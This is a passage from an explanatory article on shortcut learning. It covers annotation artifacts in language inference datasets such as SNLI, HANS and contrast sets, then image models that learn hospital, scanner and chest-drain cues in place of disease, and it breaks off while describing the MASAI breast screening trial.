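| Left open | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Add a purpose |
| Ruled out | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Add a negation |

Workers also replaced "dog" with "animal" and "guitar" with "instrument". To contradict a caption, they often wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" also signaled a contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

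Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts, cues that a dataset's creators left in it. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in contradictions. Length is also a cue. About half of the sentences with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are implied.

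The problem is the mix of examples, not the labels on individual pairs. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is correlated with contradiction in data from paid workers but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions, so negation is a spurious feature.

### Hiding sentence A

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sentence B alone, using only its words and pairs of neighboring words. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test examples right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table shows seven of those datasets.

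| Dataset | Source of sentence B | Commonest answer | Sentence B only | Best full model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote it | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote it | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Templates | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | Science exam answers | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic word swaps | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
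| MPE | Simplified captions | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |

On SPR, the network given only sentence B beat the best published result for models given both sentences. On four of the ten datasets, including SICK and MPE, it did no better than always choosing the most common answer. Its gains over that baseline were largest on datasets where workers had written sentence B, but Poliak and colleagues found no consistent pattern among the other datasets.

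*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also find the answer from sentence B alone when language models, rather than workers, wrote the pairs. A classifier trained on one language model's sentences did better on another language model's sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share some patterns.

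Gururangan and colleagues cite three studies from 2016 and 2017 in which leading systems for answering questions about pictures also exploited biases in the dataset. If most questions that begin "How many" have the same answer, for instance, a system can do well on them without using the picture. DROP, a set of questions about written passages, has the same flaw, since the most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Some tasks that pair words with pictures can also be solved without the words. Gururangan and colleagues mention models that had to find the object a phrase describes and did well without being given the phrase.

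### Whether full models use the cue

A high score with sentence A hidden proves that the dataset contains a cue, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their sentence-B classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three leading models that were given both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

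They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that, although the easy examples may also be easier for other reasons. But the score of 72.7% on examples where the cues are missing or misleading is more than twice what guessing would give. A model that ignored sentence A could hardly have done so well, so the full models must have used both sentences to some extent.

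Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, stated this objection explicitly and tested it. They took examples that a model could answer from sentence B alone and edited the context so that the right answer changed. Full models still used the edited context, even where sentence B strongly suggested the old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, but found that full models sometimes do rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data.

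### Word overlap and HANS

Hiding sentence A cannot expose a shortcut that uses both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models were answering "A implies B" whenever all the words of B also appear in A. In MultiNLI's training data, this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in A but not in B, so a model could keep the overlap rule and learn an exception for negation.

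To test the idea, they built a dataset called HANS in which B always reuses words from A. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. In half of the pairs A implies B, and in the other half it does not. The pairs cover three kinds of overlap, with misleading examples such as these:

- Same words: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor."
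- Unbroken run of words: "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced."
- Complete clause: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept."

They trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives each sentence's grammatical structure. BERT, a Google model, had already been pre-trained on a large body of text. HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The last three columns give accuracy on pairs where A does not imply B.

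| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI test | Same words | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

When A did imply B, the models were right 93% to 100% of the time. BERT nearly always answered that A implied B, as a model following the overlap rule would. Its average over both halves, about 55%, does not distinguish this pattern from guessing.

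BERT did not always follow the rule. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", and about half of the pairs where the answer depended on a word such as "if" or "unless". But it got none right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

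Some of the sentences are hard for people too. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 online workers for missing at least one very simple control question, and the rest averaged 76%. Three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves of the test (75% and 77%), so word overlap is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

### Arguments with the cue words balanced

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised that BERT's best run reached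 77%, close to the 80% average of untrained people.

When the claim and the reason were hidden, BERT had no argument to judge, but it still reached 71% in its best run using only the two assumptions. One cue was the word "not". When only one assumption contained it, that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. In the test data alone the figure was just 52%, so BERT must have used other cues too.

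Restoring the reason raised the best score from 71% to 75%, and restoring the claim raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao added the two gains to 71% and concluded that cues account for the whole 77%. That sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. In a typical run, restoring the reason or the claim lowered the score.

The second experiment is much more convincing. For every example, it added a copy with the opposite claim, which makes the other assumption correct. For instance, if the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption is that other search engines redirect to it. The wording of the two assumptions stays the same, so any rule based only on that wording gets one example in each pair right and the other wrong. On this balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

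Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes these trained models, but they had learned the task from only 1,210 examples, and BERT might have learned argument comprehension from better data.

### The dataset or the learner

Researchers disagree about whether to blame the datasets or the models for such failures. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. Other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, but MultiNLI contains few examples in which that distinction decides the answer. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT's score on every part of HANS rose to 100%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

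BERT could simply have memorized the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT rejected 97% of pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", up from 25%, without having trained on that template. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passive pairs where the first sentence does imply the second, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". This was probably because every passive sentence among the added examples had the opposite answer, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them in place of the old one.

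They also tested the retrained BERT on comparisons, which HANS does not contain. Its accuracy on pairs where A does not imply B rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

The choice of model also affects whether the overlap rule is learned. SPINN and ESIM were trained on the same MultiNLI pairs, but SPINN scored 11% on the complete-clause examples and ESIM scored 1%, so the data must have contained some evidence against the rule that ESIM did not pick up. BERT's advantage could come from its design or its pre-training, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The evidence therefore supports attributing the failures to both the data, in which the overlap rule usually worked, and the models, which differed in how readily they learned it.

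### Small edits that change the answer

HANS tests for one suspected shortcut. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed a more general method called contrast sets. Experts change an ordinary test example slightly, so that the right answer changes but most of the incidental cues stay. For example, the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but describes the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Besides accuracy, the team measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

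| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Statements about two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| What a phrase like "with great urgency" describes | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency is always the lowest of the three numbers because it requires several correct answers at once. For movie reviews, multiplying the two accuracies gives 79%, so a consistency of 77.8% adds little information. For the phrases, the product is 30%, but consistency is 17.3%. The model evidently tended to give the same answer before and after the edit, as it would if it ignored the end of the phrase.

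To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, members of the team answered examples that other members had edited, from four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on those datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can expose a model's faults but cannot show that it has none, because no one can write every possible edit. Researchers have since applied the same idea to altered mathematics problems.

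Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used edited examples for training as well as testing. They paid online workers to revise movie reviews and SNLI sentences so that a different answer became correct, without making unnecessary changes. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs scored 90.4% on the ordinary test, 74.3% when workers had revised sentence B, and only 54.3% when they had revised sentence A. A network given only sentence B fell from 69.0% to 15.4% on the pairs with a revised sentence A, far below chance, because the edits had changed the correct answers but not the sentence it was given.

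BERT's 54.3% lies well above that, so it was making some use of sentence A. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that full models can safely ignore the cues in B. To see whether edited examples would help in training, Kaushik and colleagues compared two training sets of 8,300 pairs each:

| Training pairs | Ordinary test | Sentence A revised | Sentence B revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
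| Ordinary and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

Training on the revised pairs lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on the ordinary test and raised it by 20 points where sentence A had changed. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, which makes this a favorable test. The evidence for movie reviews is broader. BERT trained on a mixture of original and revised movie reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of reviews, all original.

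*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that human editors tend to change only a few of the features that determine the answer. If editors always reverse a review's sentiment by replacing its adjectives, a model may learn to rely on adjectives and neglect other relevant evidence.

### Whether any single word should predict the answer

All these studies treat some cues as illegitimate without giving a general rule for which ones. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a very strict rule. In a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the answer. With two possible answers, this means

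p(answer | word) = 0.5 for every word.

Their example is the word "amazing" in a movie review. It usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader does not judge by the word alone. The researchers accept that relying on the word is sensible if the aim is just to sort reviews accurately, but their rule applies to tests meant to measure understanding.

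They also showed how easily a dataset violates the rule. Suppose "amazing" starts out equally common in positive and negative reviews, but whoever assembles the dataset discards a fraction r of the negative ones that contain it. All the positive ones survive and a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones do, so

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is one half, two thirds of the remaining reviews with "amazing" are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves that proportion unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect.

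To find such biases, the team compared the share p̂ of a word's n appearances that go with one answer to the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

SNLI has three answers, so p₀ is one third. The team tested about 28,000 words and set a high threshold to limit false alarms. A word that appears 100 times counts as biased if about 57% of its appearances go with one answer, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs only about 36%. Very many words exceeded the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". The statistic was an early way to search for cues automatically.

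Models trained on SNLI had picked up these weaker biases. When the team gave a model a single word as input, the model's probability for an answer was on average 8 to 15 points higher for the words most associated with that answer than for the least associated. The team acknowledges that single words are very unnatural input, so the effect in a full sentence may be different.

Their analysis also implies that edits should change the right answer about half the time. The edits to the yes-or-no questions came close to that, and most single-word biases disappeared from the edited questions. Every edit to the movie reviews changed the answer, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. That makes sense because if "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews and editors leave it in place, it will appear mostly in positive ones in the edited set. Combining the originals with the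 edited versions, as Kaushik and colleagues did, balances such words.

Several researchers have argued that the rule is too strict. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the answer even though changing it would never change the answer, and that a word can affect the answer without correlating with it. Almost every word will correlate with the answer to some degree, so he concludes that people need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are dangerous. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates words that have nothing to do with the answer from words that help determine it but don't settle it on their own. For example, a model should ignore a film director's name, but it cannot ignore "not".

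Enforcing the rule causes practical problems. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves cues in the data and too much removes meaningful information. Gururangan and colleagues had already noticed that deleting all the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction. The strict rule is therefore more useful as a caution about interpreting benchmark scores than as a method for building training data.

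### Generated edits in 2025

Newly trained models can still pick up the old cues. In 2025, Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on SNLI, and it scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with sentence B alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds "not" and "nobody" among the main signs of contradiction. Its training method gives less weight to examples that a model can solve from sentence B alone, and leaving that step out lowers accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. But models can use the cues to score well on the ordinary SNLI test, so this difference is little evidence of how much the method reduces reliance on them.

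Román Jaimes tried to remove the cues by having a language model, GPT-5 mini, edit the sentence pairs. He selected pairs with strongly predictive phrases such as "nobody is", and the model changed sentence A just enough to make a different answer correct. Sentence B stayed the same, so each phrase now appeared with conflicting answers. He kept only the edited pairs that two language models both approved.

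On a test of 468 original pairs and an edited version of each, the ordinary ELECTRA-Small got 81.6% of the individual pairs right, but it got both versions right in only 63.5% of cases. These figures imply that in nearly every other case it got exactly one version right, as one would expect if sentence B often determined its answer.

Further training on only the edited pairs and their originals raised consistency to 81.0% but reduced accuracy on the ordinary test to 84.1%. Adding an equal number of ordinary pairs, resampled for each pass through the data, gave the same consistency and kept accuracy on the ordinary test at 88.4%.

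The improvement is far too large to be sampling error, but the test favored the model. The same procedure produced the training and test edits and targeted many of the same phrases in both, and GPT-5 mini was also one of the two judges. The model may therefore have learned what GPT-5 mini's edits look like as well as how to compare two sentences. Román Jaimes tested only one small model, so his results are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2025 and 2026. Scores on HANS or on Kaushik and colleagues' human-edited pairs would have been better evidence that the improvement carries over to sentences from another source.

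## Medical scans from 2018: reading the hospital instead of the disease

Medical researchers can get test data from another source by asking a second hospital for its scans. When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had tested a neural network for reading X-rays this way. They studied pneumonia, a lung infection that doctors diagnose partly from chest X-rays.

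### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The team collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, where pneumonia was far from equally common.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Average age | X-rays labeled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

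Part of the difference was real. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labels probably added to the difference, because Mount Sinai's labeling software counted pneumonia even if the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two.

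The team trained the same convolutional network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images, and on both together, then tested each version on X-rays that were not in its training data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training images | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
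| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on its own held-out test and 0.815 in Indiana. But when the team scored the two systems separately, it reached only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, about the same as the networks trained on each system alone. So its high combined score must have come largely from comparing patients at one system with patients at the other.

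### What the hospital alone predicts

Imagine a model that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. The counts in the first table are enough to work out its AUC. Of the X-rays with pneumonia at the two systems, a fraction a came from Mount Sinai, and of those without it, a fraction b came from NIH:

a = 14,515 / (14,515 + 1,353) = 0.915

b = 110,767 / (110,767 + 27,881) = 0.799

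The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it. This model orders the pair correctly if the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens with probability ab, or 73% of the time. If both come from the same system, which happens 25% of the time, they tie, and a tie counts as half. In the remaining 2% of pairs, the order is wrong. Altogether,

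AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule on their test images, a sample of the full set. The rule uses only each patient's hospital, yet its AUC is higher than any of the networks achieved within a single hospital system.

A network can follow such a rule only if it can recognize the hospital from the image. The team trained one to do that, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One giveaway was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The likely causes include small differences in how hospitals take, process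 and compress images. (Tissue slides from different hospitals raise the same difficulty.)

Using a model at only one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network identified without error whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

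### Changing only the prevalence

A network can recognize the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. Only the division of cases between the hospital systems changed.

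| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at the two training systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing which hospital a scan came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on scans from the training hospitals and from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's score rose on scans from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the team changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia while keeping the size of the training set and the overall rate of disease the same.

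The evidence that the shortcut also made the network worse in Indiana is weaker. The AUC there fell from 0.732 to as low as 0.641, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlap considerably (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

The small number of cases also affects the study's main comparison between home and outside scores. The networks performed significantly worse outside in three of five comparisons: the NIH network at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at NIH, and the jointly trained network in Indiana. The two networks trained on a single system also scored a little lower in Indiana than at home, but those differences could easily have been due to chance. The jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so pooling the data had apparently made its home score a poor guide to its score elsewhere without damaging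 the network.

### COVID-19 in borrowed collections

In many early datasets for detecting COVID-19, the source of an image predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly, whereas the hospital predicted it only partly in the Mount Sinai and NIH data. Few X-rays of the new disease were available in early 2020, so developers took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another.

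DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. They took 408 X-rays, about three quarters of them from patients with COVID-19, from an online repository that had gathered them from scientific papers and websites. They added 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. In an article from the team's department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021), Janizek uses the term "worst-case confounding" for the extreme form of this arrangement, in which all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. A model can then succeed by recognizing the dataset.

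The team also built a second dataset that they expected to be less prone to shortcuts, because both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the second. A network trained on the Spanish data scored 0.995 on its own dataset and 0.70 on the first. DeGrave and colleagues say that the first network lost half of its predictive performance, which is roughly true if performance means AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing. By that measure, the first network fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of 47%, and the Spanish network lost 60%.

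A difference in what counted as COVID-19 could also have caused the drop. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and may have had normal-looking lungs. The team therefore relabeled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, with an AUC of 0.973 on internal test data and 0.74 on external data. Two simpler models did no better on the external data.

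Heatmaps of the networks' decisions often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the picture and the patient's shoulders. As with the horse pictures and their copyright tag, the team checked this by editing images. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's estimated probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the patient with it, the odds fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, so the answer stayed the same. Swapping random patches of equal size usually had much less effect. (Synthetic edits by a second kind of network also changed the markers.)

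In another pair of images, where the heatmaps had not highlighted the markers, swapping the markers made almost no difference. The markers therefore mattered a great deal in some images and hardly at all in others, and we can't tell from a few edited images which was more common. The fall in AUC is better evidence about the networks' overall performance.

DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

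### Contrast and sharpness

Cropping can remove a side marker, but some cues run through the whole picture. The contrast and sharpness of an X-ray depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. They are hard to remove because a diseased lung also shows up as differences in contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a way to look for them in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it:

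1. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays and divided them at random into two halves.
2. They changed the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. No image showed disease, so the network could learn only the difference in contrast. They trained a second network on sharpness in the same way.
3. They tested both networks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals and the same months. The networks should not be able to separate the two groups, and their AUCs were indeed close to 0.5.
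4. They added the cue to one of the groups. The AUC became perfect, so the networks could detect the cue when it was present.

They then ran the two networks on other collections. On COVIDx, a public dataset that many developers had used, the AUC for separating patients with and without COVID-19 was 0.84 for the sharpness network and 0.81 for the contrast network, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as on the Henry Ford data.

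Finally, they trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, which was of similar size.

| Training data | Held-out test | Wisconsin hospitals | Spanish hospitals | Collection from many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone who compared only the held-out scores would have chosen the COVIDx model, which did much worse than the Henry Ford model everywhere else. The Henry Ford model's modest held-out score of 0.78 was close to its scores at other hospitals. So a held-out score can be a good guide to performance elsewhere when the people who collect the data take positive and negative cases from the same places at the same time.

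The experiment proves that COVIDx contained contrast and sharpness cues, but not that the COVIDx model relied on those two in particular, since the dataset may well have contained others. Clinical records don't list properties like contrast and sharpness, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that an audit comparing accuracy only across recorded categories will miss them.

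### Two machines of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether buying identical equipment would solve the problem. They used photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off in response. The images can show how much oxygen the blood carries.

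The team examined four machines of the same model, each with its own pattern of sensor noise, laser energy or broken sensors. For the main experiments, they used calf images from 295 people, taken with two of the machines. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, and 142 were healthy.

The researchers first cleaned the images by filling in for broken sensors, correcting others that responded too early, reducing noise and lining up the depth of the skin. This made the visible differences between the machines much smaller, but a network still identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0. On a patch 3 millimeters square, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one.

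They then trained networks to detect the disease, varying the correlation between machine and diagnosis in the training data from −1 to 1. If half the people are sick and each machine scans half of the people, a correlation of 0.5 in either direction means that guessing the diagnosis from the machine alone is right 75% of the time. A network trained at −0.5 did well on test images where the correlation was −0.5 or closer to −1. Its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. It also tended to classify people as sick if they were scanned on one machine and healthy if they were scanned on the other.

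The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25 (62.5% agreement). At a perfect correlation, the network's answers depended entirely on the machine. Networks trained with no correlation performed about equally well on both machines, and their AUC was stable across all test sets. They could presumably still recognize the machine, but doing so didn't help them predict the diagnosis.

Bender and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to use a shortcut when the cue is much easier to detect than the disease. In their data, the machine could be identified perfectly, while the AUC for the disease was only about 0.77. They caution that their two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart. A second network design gave similar results, so the problem is less likely to be specific to the first.

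### A cue that every hospital shares

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that it may not. If men and women have COVID-19 at different rates, for example, a network could gain accuracy by detecting a patient's sex, which it can do from X-rays at any hospital. Some of the positioning differences in the team's first dataset also appeared in the second, so the networks' outside scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may still partly reflect shortcuts. The team's conclusion that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the outside scores came from shared cues.

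Chest drains are a clearer example. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly let it out through a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model can detect many collapsed lungs by finding the drain. This shortcut will work at other hospitals because they use drains too, but it fails for a patient who has just arrived and has no drain yet.

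Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found this problem in a widely used type of model trained on the NIH collection (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for drains.

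| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

By this count, 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Those patients are usually out of danger. The model was less accurate for untreated patients, who needed a diagnosis most because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

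The 80% figure may be too high. If the team compared both groups with the same X-rays of people without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs. That average is 0.91 if 80% of cases had a drain and 0.87 if about 60% did. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than half of the cases had a drain in a later sample of 3,543 from the same collection. Non-experts supplied many of that sample's labels, so the true share is uncertain.

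A model can do worse on one group of patients without using a shortcut, because that group may be harder to diagnose. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and the difficulty of seeing subtle fractures is enough to explain that gap. In patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, the collapse might likewise be smaller and harder to see.

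Olesen and colleagues provide better evidence about drains. They trained new networks on the NIH images and on CheXpert, another public collection. The networks were more confident that a lung had collapsed when the X-ray showed a drain. In CheXpert, this was true even for patients whose lungs had not collapsed, so how hard a collapsed lung is to see cannot explain the difference.

The drains also help explain why earlier studies had found different accuracy for men and women. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so the shortcut would cause more false alarms among men. The difference in AUC between the sexes was statistically significant on ordinary test data, but not when the team made drains equally common in men and women. However, the 972 X-rays with drain labels may have been too few to detect a small difference.

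The same study suggests that the network uses heart monitor wires as a cue for atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung fails to inflate. Among patients without the condition, wires appeared in 95% of the sampled X-rays that the network handled worst and in 10% of those it handled best. Among patients with it, wires appeared in 50% of the worst-handled X-rays and 99% of the best-handled. A network that treated wires as a sign of disease would produce this pattern. But the researchers did not edit the wires out of any images, so the evidence is weaker than for the COVID-19 side markers.

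*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models that process both images and text can also fail on particular findings despite good average accuracy.

### Trials in breast screening

All these tests used stored images, as have most evaluations of AI for breast screening. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway. It estimated that software could reduce the number of images radiologists read by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Such an estimate assumes that future patients and equipment will resemble past ones and that radiologists will work the same way once they have the software.

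A prospective trial tests those assumptions by using the software on new patients and following what happens to them. The largest randomized example is a Swedish trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports its main results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

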